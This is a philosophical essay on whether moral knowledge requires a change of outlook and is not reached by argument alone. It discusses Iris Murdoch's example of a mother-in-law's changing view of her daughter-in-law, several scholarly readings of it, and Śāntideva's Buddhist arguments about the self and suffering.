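# Can moral knowledge be reached through a change of outlook rather than by argument alone?

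## What would it be to learn a moral truth by a change of outlook?

Moral epistemology asks whether and how people can know what is good, what is right and what they owe to one another. Philosophers have long disagreed about the role of argument in moral knowledge. Many hold that such knowledge comes from weighing reasons that any competent thinker can follow. Others, going back to Plato, hold that a person may be unable to grasp a moral truth until they see and feel differently, and that argument alone does not bring about this change. Iris Murdoch (1919–1999), a British novelist and philosopher who taught at Oxford until 1963, gives a much-discussed example in her essay *The Idea of Perfection*, in The Yale Review.

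A mother, M, thinks her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, undignified, sometimes rude and always tiresomely juvenile. She dislikes D's accent and clothes and feels that her son has married beneath him. M is a very correct person, so she hides all this and treats D impeccably. But she is also capable of self-criticism. She admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually her view of D changes, though her behaviour, which was faultless from the start, does not. D now seems to her refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified.

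Murdoch lets the reader suppose that D has emigrated or died, so that whatever changes does so in M's mind. In *The Case of M and D in Context*, Jamieson (2020) takes the point to be that M learns something morally important about D without acquiring any new information about her. This is clearest if D is dead, because if M can still observe her, a sceptic can say that M picks up more evidence in the ordinary way.

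Murdoch wrote the story to oppose a picture of the mind she found in the Oxford philosopher Stuart Hampshire, on which thought is only daydreaming unless it aims at a conclusion, in action or in judgement. A defender of that picture can say that M's change means only that she would now say different things about D if she spoke her mind. Murdoch answers that this could be true even if nothing had gone on in M's mind in the meantime, whereas M has been doing something worthwhile. That seems right, but the dispute about moral knowledge depends on the further question of whether M has also *learned* something.

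M's outlook changes in the story. A person's outlook is what they notice, the concepts they apply to it, and how they respond emotionally. M used to notice D's lack of ceremony, think "rude" and wince; later the same manner strikes her as unaffected and she warms to it. Argument is reasoning from premises a person already accepts to a conclusion they can then accept. M does some of that too. She accepts that she is jealous and that jealous people judge unfairly, and it follows that she should not trust her low opinion of D. But this conclusion is about M. It gives her a reason to look again at D, who might still turn out to be vulgar. The dispute is over the step from "I may have misjudged her" to "she is spontaneous".

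According to the transformation conception, people grasp objective moral truth only through a change in their outlook. A reasons-based view is any view on which moral knowledge comes from recognising and weighing reasons, in a way open to any rational agent. A philosopher who holds a reasons-based view will say that M had the evidence about D all along, weighed it badly because she was jealous, and then weighed it properly.

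"Transformation conception" describes a family of views, not an established school. The nearest published label is probably "an ethics of transformation through knowledge of reality", which is how Carpenter (2025) describes Murdoch's view in *‘It is perfectly obvious that goodness is connected with knowledge’*. In Carpenter's phrase, knowledge changes the knower, whereas the transformation conception makes a changed outlook a condition of knowing. The two ideas fit together well enough in M's case, where each fresh look at D changes M a little and lets her see a little more.

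It is also unsettled how large a change of outlook has to be. Liberti's *Moral Paradigm Shifts* classifies moral changes as active or passive, abrupt or gradual, and peripheral or core. M's change is plainly active and gradual. The American philosopher Stanley Cavell thought it peripheral, because M gets over her snobbery in only one case and he found no sign that she comes to see herself, or the possibilities of her world, differently. Jamieson grants that the bare story permits this reading, but argues from Murdoch's other early writings that M has to rework the words she judges with and learn a new humility. Cavell's doubt limits what the example can prove about whole lives. But M's change can still be a change of outlook, since a person can change what she notices about her daughter-in-law, and how she describes and feels about her, without changing how she sees anyone else.

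### Who denies what

The transformation conception combines three claims, and one can accept some without the others. The *realist claim* is that there are objective moral truths. The *outlook claim* is that grasping them requires a changed outlook. The *insufficiency claim* is that argument from what a person accepts before the change cannot by itself bring them to grasp these truths.

The realist claim rests on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If realism holds for the claim that M was unjust to D in her thoughts, then M was unjust even if the whole family shared her opinion of D, and she would have remained unjust had she never reconsidered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Iris Murdoch* classes Murdoch as a realist. She believed in a moral reality outside the individual, which people can know and which moves them to act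 well when they grasp it. For her, other individual people are a central part of that reality.

Realism allows that some people can reach the truth more easily than others. Murdoch thought that some reasons are reasons for only a few people, the kind we hint at when we say "You'd have to know her." Such reasons can still be objective, just as a slightly flat violin is flat even if an untrained listener can't hear it.

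R. M. Hare, whose *The Language of Morals* (1952) was highly influential in Oxford, rejected the realist claim. On his account, moral statements are prescriptions, which tell people what to do and which the speaker must be ready to extend to everyone in a relevantly similar situation. He divides the meaning of a word such as "rude" into a neutral description and an evaluation that the speaker adds. If he is right, M made no discovery about D. D spoke without ceremony all along, and M went from condemning this to approving of it. As Jamieson points out, on a view of this kind nobody can say that M learned anything of moral significance. Murdoch's case depends on denying that "spontaneous" and "undignified" can be divided in this way. Philosophers call such words thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. Hare could still agree that M changed profoundly and that no argument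 compelled her to, but he would deny that there was a truth for her to find.

A moral realist with a reasons-based view accepts that truth and rejects the outlook claim. On this view, M needed to correct a bias, and an impartial stranger with the same facts could have reached the right verdict on D without any inner struggle. Murdoch's best-known criticisms do not quite apply to this view. She compared the moral psychology of her contemporaries to a visit to a shop, in which a free customer surveys the goods objectively and then picks. Her target was the idea that the will chooses its values from among neutral facts, and someone who thinks that reasons determine which values are correct also rejects that idea.

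One can also accept the outlook claim and reject the insufficiency claim. On this view, M has to see D differently, but a good argument can make her do so. Suppose a friend points out that M forgives in her son the same bluntness that she calls rude in D. M cares about consistency, so she revises her view of D. Arguments like this surely work sometimes, but they cannot determine which judgment M revises, because she could be just as consistent by thinking worse of her son. A defender of the insufficiency claim will say that only looking at D settles which judgment to revise, while a critic will say that a further argument could.

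W. D. Ross and H. A. Prichard, the leading English intuitionists of the generation before Murdoch, illustrate the converse combination. They thought that people know basic moral truths directly, without inferring them from anything, and they did not require anyone to undergo a transformation first. (Murdoch disliked their ethics intensely; Jamieson quotes a 1945 letter dismissing it as milk and water.) So proving that argument cannot supply some moral knowledge would not establish the outlook claim, because intuition might supply that knowledge instead.

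The outlook claim also comes in three strengths. The strong form covers all moral truth. Augustine held something like this, since he thought that no one could know the truth while still living wickedly. An essay in the magazine Commonweal connects his remark with the historian Pierre Hadot's account of ancient philosophy as a way of life. On Hadot's account, nearly every school prescribed exercises for remaking oneself as the way to see the universe truly. The moderate form covers only some moral truths, such as those about particular people or those that involve ideas like love and repentance. In the weak form, a changed outlook merely helps, so M judges better when she is less jealous, much as a juror judges better when well rested.

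Almost no one with a reasons-based view needs to resist the weak form, because it doesn't require a change of outlook. The strong form has trouble with easy cases. A playground bully, for example, seems to know that it is wrong to take a smaller child's lunch. Murdoch's essay in The Yale Review fits the moderate form best. She allows that a person who goes somewhere because they promised to, or who pays a bill on receiving it, may need only a reason and an act. She wonders whether people might go on learning every concept without end, even "red", but claims this only for some concepts. Still, she treats few cases as this easy, and says that in morals nobody can rest entirely at the conventional level.

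### Understanding, justification and motivation

A defender of the strong form could reply that the bully can repeat the rule but does not really grasp the wrong. Whether this is a good reply depends on what "grasp" means. A change of outlook might be necessary for understanding a moral claim, for being justified in believing it, or for being moved by it. These are different theses, each with different evidence for it.

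Murdoch's argument is mainly about understanding. She says a person can be rational and speak the language without knowing what all the necessary moral words mean. A child can pick up one sense of "love" from the nursery rhyme about Mary's lamb, which loved her and followed her to school, but by forty the same person has a different idea of love. Jamieson adds that an adult has learned that a former lover who follows Mary around against her wishes is obsessed with her and does not love her, even though the outward behaviour resembles the lamb's. If moral concepts deepen in this way, argument is limited because a person cannot accept a premise, or reason to a conclusion, that they do not yet understand.

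Talking can still help someone grasp these concepts. Murdoch thinks that M could get help from someone who knew D and whose way of describing people M could begin to follow, as a good critic helps a viewer in front of a painting. The helper applies words to something both people are looking at, rather than deriving a conclusion from what M already believes. A reasons-based philosopher may answer that this is still teaching, and that any competent person could in principle learn from it. That is a fair answer, but it implies that competence here includes much more than logic. The story of M is also imperfect support for the thesis about understanding, because M presumably already understood the word "spontaneous" before she applied it to D.

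Her case looks more like one of justification. M understood the claim that D was spontaneous but was badly placed to judge it, because jealousy and snobbery shaped what she noticed. In *Moral Transformation and Duties of Beneficence*, Rajczi (2019) explores the more general idea that most people have unreliable moral intuitions and must become better people before they can reliably judge how to behave. He describes an experience that brings about such a change and argues that it could affect people's views on what they owe to the global poor. The thesis about justification threatens reasons-based views because moral arguments often start from a judgement that strikes the reasoner as obvious. If that judgement is distorted, careful reasoning will carry the distortion through to the conclusion. The natural reply is that reasoning can also expose a distortion, as M's self-criticism does.

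Someone may understand that they ought to visit a lonely relative, have excellent grounds for believing it, and still not care. If a change of outlook were necessary only to make them care, reasons-based views of moral *knowledge* would lose nothing, since the person would already know the truth. Two positions challenge this division, in which reasons supply the knowledge and a change of outlook supplies the motivation. Murdoch holds that anyone who really apprehends another person is already moved, so indifference is a sign of not having seen them. On the reasons-based side, some philosophers think that desires, as well as beliefs, are open to reason. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, asks whether intrinsic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake, are open to reasoned criticism. He rejects the answer he gave in his earlier *The Moral Problem* and looks for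 a better one in the nature of agency. The issue is close to a dispute between Bernard Williams and John McDowell over whether people can have reasons that they could not reach by deliberating from their present motivations.

### What causes a belief and what justifies it

Murdoch lists several motives that might prompt M's second look: a sense of justice, an effort to love D, love for her son, or reluctance to think of him as unfortunate or mistaken. She says some people would conclude that M deludes herself. These are hypotheses about what *caused* M's new belief. A cause need not *justify* the belief by giving M good grounds for thinking it true. If a drug made D seem delightful to M, it would fully explain the new belief but give M no reason to hold it, even if D really were delightful.

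The distinction between what causes a belief and what justifies it applies to both of M's opinions. Showing that her first opinion came from jealousy at most removes a reason for trusting it, and does not show that it was false. Likewise, showing that a change of outlook produced her second opinion does not show that the opinion is knowledge. The distinction also applies to beliefs reached by argument. A person can accept a sound argument because it flatters them, and then the justification it contains played no part in causing the belief.

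For the outlook claim to be true, then, the change in M must not only cause the new belief but also put her in a position to see something in D that supports it. Murdoch thinks that attention does this. She took the word from the French philosopher Simone Weil and uses it for a just and loving regard directed at an individual. But she does not derive this claim about attention from the story. She says that she is imagining a case in which "moved by love or justice" is the right description of M, and that in real life this might be very hard to decide. She adds that changes for the worse are more common, and that a smart set of concepts can be a very efficient means of corruption. If clever friends had talked M out of affection for D and into contempt, she might also feel that she was finally seeing D clearly.

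## Why would seeing other people truly require a change in the one who looks?

Murdoch's case for M's second view rests on a general account of why people misjudge one another. She gives it in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), a book of three essays, one of which contains the story of M and D. Setiya (2013), in *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good*, counts the difficulty of finding definite arguments in her work among the reasons why philosophers have neglected it. Still, the book does contain an argument, which runs roughly like this:

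1. People mostly see one another through self-centred fantasy, which distorts what they notice.
2. The same fantasy supplies the descriptions they reason from, so careful reasoning can leave the distortion in place.
3. Attention weakens the fantasy.
4. What a person then sees is real, and they do not choose it.
5. Someone who sees it will usually act well.

If these claims are true, most people must change before they can see others truly, and reasoning from what they already believe will not be enough to change them.

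### How fantasy gets into the premises

The argument goes back to the allegory of the cave in Plato's *Republic*. Prisoners who have been chained since childhood watch shadows that a fire behind them casts on a wall. They take the shadows for all of reality, and some become expert at predicting which shadow will come next. To learn what is real, a prisoner has to turn round, face the painful light of the fire and climb out to where he can eventually look at the sun, which stands for the Good. The expert prisoners reason quite well, but only about shadows, and they could never discover the fire behind them by getting better at this.

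Murdoch interprets the fire in Plato's cave as the self. She thinks that a prisoner who has just turned round may mistake it for the sun, as people do when they become so interested in examining themselves that they look no further. M avoids this mistake because she notices her jealousy and then looks at D. Carpenter remarks that Murdoch adapts Plato to her own purposes here, and that this reading is not obvious from the text. Plato knew that ambition and the need for status are dangerous, but egoism plays a larger part in Murdoch's account than in his.

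She also drew on Freud. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she describes the psyche as an egocentric system of quasi-mechanical energy, largely shaped by its own history and hard for its owner to understand or control. Gomes (2026), in *Iris Murdoch on God and Good*, notes that she presents this as a secular version of original sin, and elsewhere offers much the same picture without Freud, as an assumption supported by experience of human beings. She therefore needs only the modest claim that people often see others in ways that suit themselves and find this hard to notice, which can be true even if Freud's theory is not. Few readers will dispute that claim, though it is weaker than her remark that fantasy is a stronger force than reason.

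Fantasy in Murdoch's sense is different from selfishness. A son may spend a lot of time and money arranging outings for his widowed mother because he imagines she is lonely, when she would much rather be left to her garden. His kindness depends on a false picture of her, even though he isn't putting his interests ahead of hers. This separates Murdoch from the British moralists who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treated the motive of benevolence as if it were enough to bring about another person's good.

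False pictures come with their own vocabulary. In her essay in The Yale Review, Murdoch says that psychic energy readily goes into building convincing, coherent but false pictures. Her example is the words M first uses for D: pert, common, juvenile. Each word supports the others. When D interrupts someone, M counts it as pertness and finds her opinion confirmed. She can then reason without error from "D is pert" to "D will embarrass my son in company". Checking her beliefs for consistency wouldn't help much, because they are already consistent. M does need better evidence, but her vocabulary also shapes what she counts as evidence.

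### Attention and unselfing

Murdoch took the idea of attention from Weil (1909–1943), a political activist who became a kind of Christian mystic. For Weil, attention is a passive waiting in which people empty themselves to be ready for a truth. They can attend to other people or to subjects of study, but the ultimate object of attention is God. Murdoch dropped God, and on the usual reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, she also made attention more active, so that M decides to look again and keeps at it. *Unselfing*, Murdoch's word for the weakening of self-centred fantasy, also goes back to Weil, who wrote of "decreation".

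Murdoch's best-known example of unselfing involves no effort. She is looking out of a window, anxious and resentful, brooding on some damage to her prestige, when she sees a hovering kestrel. For a moment she thinks of nothing but the kestrel. When she thinks about her prestige again, it seems less important, though she has learned nothing new about the matter and nobody has given her a reason to mind the damage less.

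Murdoch also recommends learning a language such as Russian, whose structure the learner must respect and cannot change. Carpenter contrasts this with Plato, who wanted philosophers to study mathematics because its objects are exact, stable and open to explanation. For Murdoch, mathematics would work, but so would Russian or looking properly at a piece of countryside. This complicates the contrast between argument and a change of outlook. Following a difficult proof is reasoning, and if it makes a person humbler and more patient, then reasoning has helped to change their outlook. But the change comes from the discipline of following the proof, because the theorem itself implies nothing about other people.

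The claim that attention weakens fantasy is also ambiguous, because "attention" can mean either trying to see someone justly or succeeding. Succeeding gets past fantasy by definition, so the claim is informative only if attention means trying, and then it is not always true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to fail. A person may not notice that anyone near them is in distress, or may notice but be too self-absorbed to keep their mind on the other person. They may also concentrate and sincerely try to be just, yet still see the other person through old resentments. Someone in this last position may feel just as M does.

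Some people see others well without having gone through anything like M's effort. Murdoch insists that philosophy must do justice to both Socrates and "the virtuous peasant", and she thought goodness was most convincing in simple people, such as unselfish mothers of large families. The argument therefore requires people to see without self-centred fantasy, but it requires a change only from those who don't already see that way, which Murdoch thought was nearly everyone. Carpenter adds that attention is in principle available to people of any education, whereas Plato's ideal of complete and defensible explanation demands exceptional intelligence and long training. A reasons-based view that set its standard of reasoning as high as Plato's would exclude far more people than Murdoch's view does.

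### Is there anything for M to know?

Hare's rejection of moral reality was part of a wider reaction against G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century Cambridge philosopher who held that goodness is a real quality that people can know. Moore's successors thought that people could be responsible and free only if the will attached value to neutral facts. Murdoch found the same idea in Jean-Paul Sartre's existentialism. She writes in The Yale Review that she agrees with Moore on almost every point.

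Hampshire's view that thinking like M's is mere daydreaming rests on an argument about how we learn words for mental events. We learn the word "decide" by watching people who say they have decided and then act. On this argument, whether someone has decided therefore depends on what they say and do, and whatever passes through their mind is at most a reflection of this. M's conduct never changes, so her thoughts would have no outward change to reflect.

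Murdoch agrees that people can be mistaken about their own thoughts and feelings, and she gives up trying to list the definite inner events that make up M's activity. But her reply draws on her view that moral concepts deepen. A man who wonders whether what he feels is repentance learned the word from public language, but he has to apply it in the light of his own history. Love and justice also contain an ideal that people can approach but never reach, so outward behaviour cannot fix their full meaning. M's attempt to see D justly is a moral activity, even if no one else could observe it, because she can do it better or worse and may be tempted to enjoy caricatures of D instead.

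This does less to show that M has gained knowledge, because people can also work for years at deepening a delusion. Murdoch connects the activity with knowledge by saying that "reality" is a normative word, and that when M is just and loving she sees D as D really is.

If M sees something real, she does not choose what she sees. According to Murdoch, people can choose only within the world they can see, and most of the choosing is already done by the time they face a crucial decision. Someone who has come to see a neighbour as frightened rather than hostile will probably have no wish to slam the door on him. Freedom then lies in constant small efforts of looking, and the ideal is to have no choices left, a condition Murdoch compares to obedience. Murdoch allows exceptions, because sometimes a person does better to ignore what they see and follow a rule, and then finds that understanding follows.

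Carpenter considers the objection that someone can know that other people's suffering is real and still do nothing about it. She answers on Murdoch's behalf that egoism is the only obstacle both to seeing truly and to love, so love remains when egoism has gone. She recognises that this is an empirical claim. The story of M cannot test it, because M already behaved beautifully to D before she saw her justly.

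### What kind of realist was Murdoch?

Philosophers disagree about what she meant by "reality", and their readings lead to different accounts of why argument falls short.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Setiya takes Murdoch to hold that reality gives people reasons that move them to act once they grasp it accurately, and that being fully rational is part of fully grasping the facts. He uses Murdoch's distinction between ordinary competence with a word and a deeper understanding of it to answer the objection that many people can apply the word "cruel" correctly and not care. He also denies that what a moral person perceives must take the form of a requirement to act, as it does for John McDowell, who treats virtue as a kind of perceptual capacity. For example, M can grasp D's spontaneity without having to do anything about it.

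On this reading, argument falls short because people lack the understanding it would have to start from. This does not put moral knowledge outside reason, and a philosopher with a reasons-based view could accept nearly all of the reading if they admitted that some reasons are available only to people whose concepts have deepened. "Open to any rational agent" would then mean open to anyone who becomes rational enough, which may take a lifetime. Murdoch might not accept this restatement. Carpenter points out that Setiya himself knows rationality is not a central concept in Murdoch's book, and Murdoch wrote that "act lovingly" will translate "act perfectly" while "act rationally" will not.

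Carpenter separates moral knowledge from argument more sharply. For Plato, the highest knowledge includes the ability to explain a thing and defend the explanation. In the *Symposium*, Socrates says that judging correctly without being able to give a reason is not knowing. By that standard, M does not know that D is spontaneous unless she can say why. Carpenter argues that Murdoch's own ideal is more like perception, and in this respect closer to Buddhist accounts of insight than to Plato. The obstacles to it are almost entirely psychological, rather than a lack of information or skill, so another argument is unlikely to help.

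Each person could end up with a private vision that nobody else can check. Carpenter answers that Murdoch's attentive person still thinks in concepts, and concepts are partly public. M can tell a friend how she came to see D as she does, and her grasp of "spontaneous" may improve as she tries to explain it. She would be sharing her view rather than proving it. Conversation therefore still has a large role, though a smaller one than Plato wanted.

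Mason (2023), in *Reconceiving Murdochian Realism*, argues that Murdoch is not a standard realist. Standard realists treat moral facts as one type of fact among others, and nearly all of them accept that two situations can differ morally only if they also differ in some non-moral way. On Mason's reading, Murdoch thinks there are no purely non-moral facts to compare. Murdoch takes reality to be what a just, honest and patient observer could see. Objectivity, for her, is a relation between a person and what they look at, and a person is objective when they do justice to it. A description of D could be correct in every detail and still fail to do her justice, for instance by dwelling on her accent and hardly mentioning her good heart.

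If Mason is right, argument from morally neutral premises cannot establish what D is really like, because there are none. But then the link between truth and a good outlook is almost true by definition, and a sceptic will ask why they should define reality that way. Mason grants that the account is in a sense circular, since people need the virtues to see reality and the virtues are what reveal it, but she doubts that this is harmful.

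Mason's reading also allows two equally virtuous people to have different moral concepts and reasons without either having missed anything, much as two good artists can depict one scene differently. This fits Murdoch's remarks about reasons that only a few people have. It fits less well with the idea that a change of outlook gives access to truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, although Murdoch, as Mason reads her, still believes that people discover values and can be badly wrong about them. Mason's account seems more faithful to what Murdoch wrote, but Setiya's is probably easier to defend to someone who does not already share Murdoch's outlook.

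### Kinder need not mean truer

M replaces harsh words with kind ones, so it is natural to suspect that she has merely become nicer about D. A jealous mother-in-law can be a sharp observer. Perhaps M was right at first that D was rude, and then talked herself out of it for her son's sake. Murdoch imagines a case where this did not happen, but that does not rule it out in other cases.

Part of the answer is that attention does not have to end in approval. If it could only improve our view of people, it would be a form of flattery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Susan Wolf holds that a person can give loving attention to someone whose faults they fully recognise. If D had been a charming bully, looking at her justly should have lowered M's opinion of her.

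This answer gives up kindness as a sign of truth, so it needs another. Carpenter asks what makes any change of view a move towards the truth, and she finds the absence of egoism insufficient. Her doubt seems right, because a referee with no stake in a match may still get decisions wrong if he doesn't know the rules. She turns instead to Murdoch's image of the Good as a magnetic centre, on which people's views would converge if they saw without distortion. M should then aim for a view of D that coheres with the rest of what she knows and that others can share. If D's colleagues and oldest friends all find her rude, M ought to think again. This is sensible advice, but it looks much like weighing evidence, which a reasons-based philosopher would have recommended from the start.

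Mason also points out that critics call some novels sentimental or self-indulgent, and that Murdoch treats these words as accusations of falsehood. M's friends could make the same accusation about her second view of D, since "sentimental" is a common word for a view that is kind but untrue. Murdoch's way of thinking therefore allows for the objection, but it gives no procedure for deciding whether the objection is correct, because people who disagree about D will also disagree about who is being sentimental.

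An unkind person who sees truly is a more awkward case. Julius King, a character in Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat* (1970), is very perceptive about other people's vanity and uses what he sees to manipulate and harm them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his attention may be accurate without being just or loving. Murdoch can say that Julius does not see others as being as real as himself, which is surely a serious failing. It is harder to say what he doesn't *know*, since he could hardly manipulate people so well without some idea of what they felt.

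If seeing people truly means seeing them accurately, Julius is evidence that it does not always require an unselfish outlook. If it means seeing them justly, he is not a counterexample, but we still need a reason to count justice as part of truth. Murdoch's argument is most persuasive about words such as "rude" and "spontaneous". Applying these accurately requires judging what matters in a person's behaviour, and jealousy or contempt can distort that judgement even when every observation is correct.

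### Wrongs that attention to individuals may miss

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum complained that Murdoch seems almost entirely uninterested in the political and social influences on how people see. Lawrence Blum has developed the point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument. People absorb stereotypes of race, class, age and much else from their society, mostly without choosing to and often without noticing. These stereotypes can distort their view of complete strangers, about whom they have no private fantasies. Both her own jealousy and the snobbery of her class distort M's view. Subduing the ego may not remove distortions that come from elsewhere. A thoroughly unselfish person could still look down on servants because everyone they grew up with did.

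Bridget Clarke, another reader of Murdoch, replies that attention can include self-criticism and, through it, criticism of society. M, for example, tells herself that she may be snobbish. But she couldn't suspect this without the concept of snobbery, which she may well have learned from other people's arguments about class.

Some wrongs cannot be seen by looking at individuals one at a time, however justly one looks. A manager may attend patiently to each member of her staff and treat them all well while the firm pays women less than men for the same work. She will find this out only by comparing salaries. Once she has the figures, she needs only the ordinary principle that equal work deserves equal pay to conclude that something is wrong. Murdoch's early essays offer little help with cases like this because they concentrate on people one meets.

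Murdoch changed her account in *Metaphysics as a Guide to Morals* (1992), where she holds that moral life also needs duties, such as the duty not to lie, which restrain people without depending on their moral sensibility. For politics she adds "axioms", such as the equal rights of women, which citizens can easily understand and invoke. She still considers the purification of consciousness fundamental to morality. Yet a person can know that women have equal rights without first learning to see any particular woman justly. She thinks these axioms came from genuine moral insight that people might never have had. But once some people have had the insight, others can learn it as a principle and argue from it.

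## Is self-centredness a mistake about the world?

Murdoch holds that self-centred fantasy leads different people into different falsehoods about one another. Other philosophers believe that all self-centred people make the same mistake of treating themselves as specially real or specially important, when nobody is. If they are right, people who become less self-centred lose an illusion as well as becoming nicer. But this view raises a difficulty for the transformation conception, since people usually correct mistakes through evidence and argument.

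The most detailed version of this view comes from Buddhism, especially from Śāntideva, a monk who by tradition lived in the eighth century at Nālandā, a monastic university in India. His long poem, the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, is a guide for the bodhisattva, someone who seeks awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. The Sanskrit word for this aspiration is *bodhicitta*.

### How confusion leads to harm

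In *Seeing Sentient Beings*, the American philosopher Jay Garfield reads the poem as "moral phenomenology", an approach to ethics chiefly concerned with how people experience the world, including themselves and one another. Western moral theories usually concentrate on actions, motives, consequences or character. On Garfield's reading, Śāntideva wants to train people to see better, and trusts that they will then act better.

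In *What is it Like to be a Bodhisattva?*, Garfield explains that on this account harm begins with confusion. People take themselves and whatever they care about to be lasting and independent, though everything changes and depends on other things. They don't reach this view by careful thought. Garfield calls it an innate cognitive instinct, and thinks that fear of death keeps it in place, because at some level people know they will die and would rather not know it. The confusion produces attachment to whatever seems to make the self secure, and aversion to whatever reminds them of its weakness. A surgeon whose hands have begun to shake may cling to his post and come to loathe the younger colleague who covers for him. He needs no theory of the self to do this, but he feels and acts as if his position ought to last for ever.

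Śāntideva prescribes practices to undo each part of this process. He tells anyone who notices anger, scorn or a craving for praise in themselves to "remain like a block of wood", neither acting nor speaking. This leaves the anger in place but gives the person time to recognise it. In later chapters he turns to cultivating patience and enthusiasm, and then to meditations against attachment, including some forty verses in which he imagines himself among rotting corpses in a charnel ground. He waits until the ninth of the ten chapters to argue at length that nothing, including the self, has an essence of its own.

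This chapter does not come first, even though confusion is supposed to be the root of the trouble. According to Garfield, this is because people are not receptive to the argument until their attachment and aversion have loosened, and even then they need meditation to make its conclusion part of how they see. Śāntideva distinguishes an early, aspirational *bodhicitta* from a later, engaged one, and compares them to wanting to travel and actually travelling.

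### Suffering without an owner

Śāntideva also argues about the self in about fifteen verses of the chapter on meditation. In *Altruism in the charnel ground*, Harris (2018) reconstructs these verses as a challenge to anyone who puts their own welfare first. Other people's suffering feels as bad to them as mine does to me, and the badness of suffering is some reason to remove it, whoever has it. If I still want to put my own suffering first, I should be able to name a difference between me and other people that justifies this.

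An opponent may say that other people's pain does not hurt me. Śāntideva replies that my future pain does not hurt me now either, yet I protect myself against it. The opponent will answer that the future pain is going to be *mine*. Śāntideva then appeals to the Buddhist doctrine of no-self, which holds that a person is a series of momentary physical and mental events that cause one another, with no soul or other lasting thing that has them. "Person" is a convenient name for the series, as "army" is for many soldiers. So no lasting self owns my future pain, and I cannot justify prioritizing it on the grounds that it is mine. Śāntideva concludes that all suffering is ownerless and that we should remove it just because it is suffering. If someone asks why we should remove any suffering at all, he says that nobody disputes that we should, and that if we should remove any of it, we should remove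 all of it.

Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, point out that several of the verses prove little by themselves. Everyone wants happiness, but this is compatible with each person looking after their own. Śāntideva compares sentient beings to the parts of a body, where the hand protects the foot without feeling its pain. But hands and feet belong to one organism, whereas people seem to have separate interests. And if he asks, "What is so special about me?", an opponent can still answer, "My suffering is mine." The argument therefore depends mostly on the doctrine of no-self.

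The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended a similar view of persons in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compares a person to a club that stops meeting and then starts again years later with many of the same members. We can know all this and still have no answer to whether it is the very same club, because there is nothing further to find out. Parfit thought that people who accept this view could reasonably conclude either that they have no reason to be specially concerned about their own future, or that they still have some reason, because memories, beliefs and desires connect them to the person they will be.

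Śāntideva needs the more extreme conclusion, but the doctrine of no-self does not seem to establish it. As Harris notes, Śāntideva accepts that we can distinguish one causal stream of events from another and call each a person. An egoist can then say that he cares more about this stream than that one.

Susan Wolf goes further, arguing that Parfit's account of persons has no implications for what we should care about. This is plausible, since learning that a friend is a series of events does not obviously give anyone less reason to be loyal to her. Harris thinks Wolf's objection probably succeeds against Parfit but not against Śāntideva, because Śāntideva can also appeal to what Buddhists say about impermanence and suffering. The thought seems to be that if wealth, status and even friendship are so unreliable, we lose little by giving up the special concern for ourselves that makes us chase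 them.

Harris thinks the meditations on corpses and lost wealth establish this premise. If so, the argument may convince only people who have already begun to see life differently. But dwelling on corpses could also make someone gloomy about ordinary life without giving any evidence that it is bad. So a defender of Śāntideva has to show that the meditator notices a truth other people avoid. This is easier to show for impermanence, which nobody seriously denies, than for the claim that ordinary life is unsatisfactory throughout.

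It is also unclear why ownerless suffering should lead to compassion instead of indifference. Someone could care about nobody's suffering, including their own, without contradiction. Śāntideva says that everyone agrees suffering should end, but perhaps each person agrees only that their own should. Robbiano and Sinha (2020), in *Realizing virtues*, suggest that his practices extend the sense of "I", and the care that usually goes with it, to other people. In one practice, the exchange of self and other, meditators put themselves in another person's place. This may well make them kinder, but it assumes that care spreads along with the sense of self, which does not follow from the doctrine that there is no self.

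The history of the text may explain some of this tension. According to Priest and colleagues, the verses on ownerless suffering seem to be later additions. The oldest known version encourages the bodhisattva to identify with others as parts of one world, so the mistake is drawing the boundary of the self too narrowly. The reviser treats the sense of self as the problem, because there is no self to draw a boundary around. Priest and colleagues doubt that the two views fit together, though they acknowledge that the Indian and Tibetan commentators treat the text as a unity.

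### Hearing, reflecting and meditating

Buddhist writers traditionally describe the growth of wisdom in three stages. A student hears a teaching, reflects on it until reasoning has settled their doubts, and then meditates on it until it shapes how things appear to them. Vasubandhu, an Indian philosopher of the fourth or fifth century, reports a comparison between the words of the teaching and a float used to cross a river. Someone who cannot swim never lets go of the float, someone who swims a little lets go now and then, and a good swimmer does without it.

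Argument is therefore part of this training, and it continues during meditation. Priest and colleagues point out that many Buddhist meditations are analytical, and that people can transform their minds by becoming familiar with an argument as well as by visualising. Harris once read the verses on suffering as a meditation against selfishness, but he now accepts that Śāntideva also means them to convince by reasoning.

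According to Garfield, meditation changes how people see things to match what they already know. He mentions the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after someone has measured them. Similarly, someone may accept that they are no more important than anyone else and still feel like the centre of the world.

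This comparison also supports the reasons-based side. Someone who has measured the lines knows they are equal, even if they still look unequal. If self-centredness is like a visual illusion, people can learn by argument that they are not specially important, and need meditation only to stop feeling as if they were.

Garfield's other main example is implicit bias. He cites research in which people more readily see an object that might be a set of keys as a gun if a Black person is holding it. He adds that committed anti-racists show this bias too. They already know that Black people have equal worth, so they need no new outlook to learn this. But they may still misjudge the particular man in front of them, and a sound general principle will not help if they reason from the belief that he is armed. The example supports the moderate form of the outlook claim, which concerns only some moral truths.

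As Garfield interprets him, Śāntideva thinks nobody ever really knows what is right and chooses what is wrong, because all vice comes from confusion. He would therefore deny that self-centred people already have moral knowledge. He would also say that a person who has followed the argument and still behaves selfishly has not fully understood it. This view makes argument insufficient for moral knowledge, but only because it sets a very high standard for knowing. By an ordinary standard, a man can know that he ought to share an inheritance with his sister and still keep all of it.

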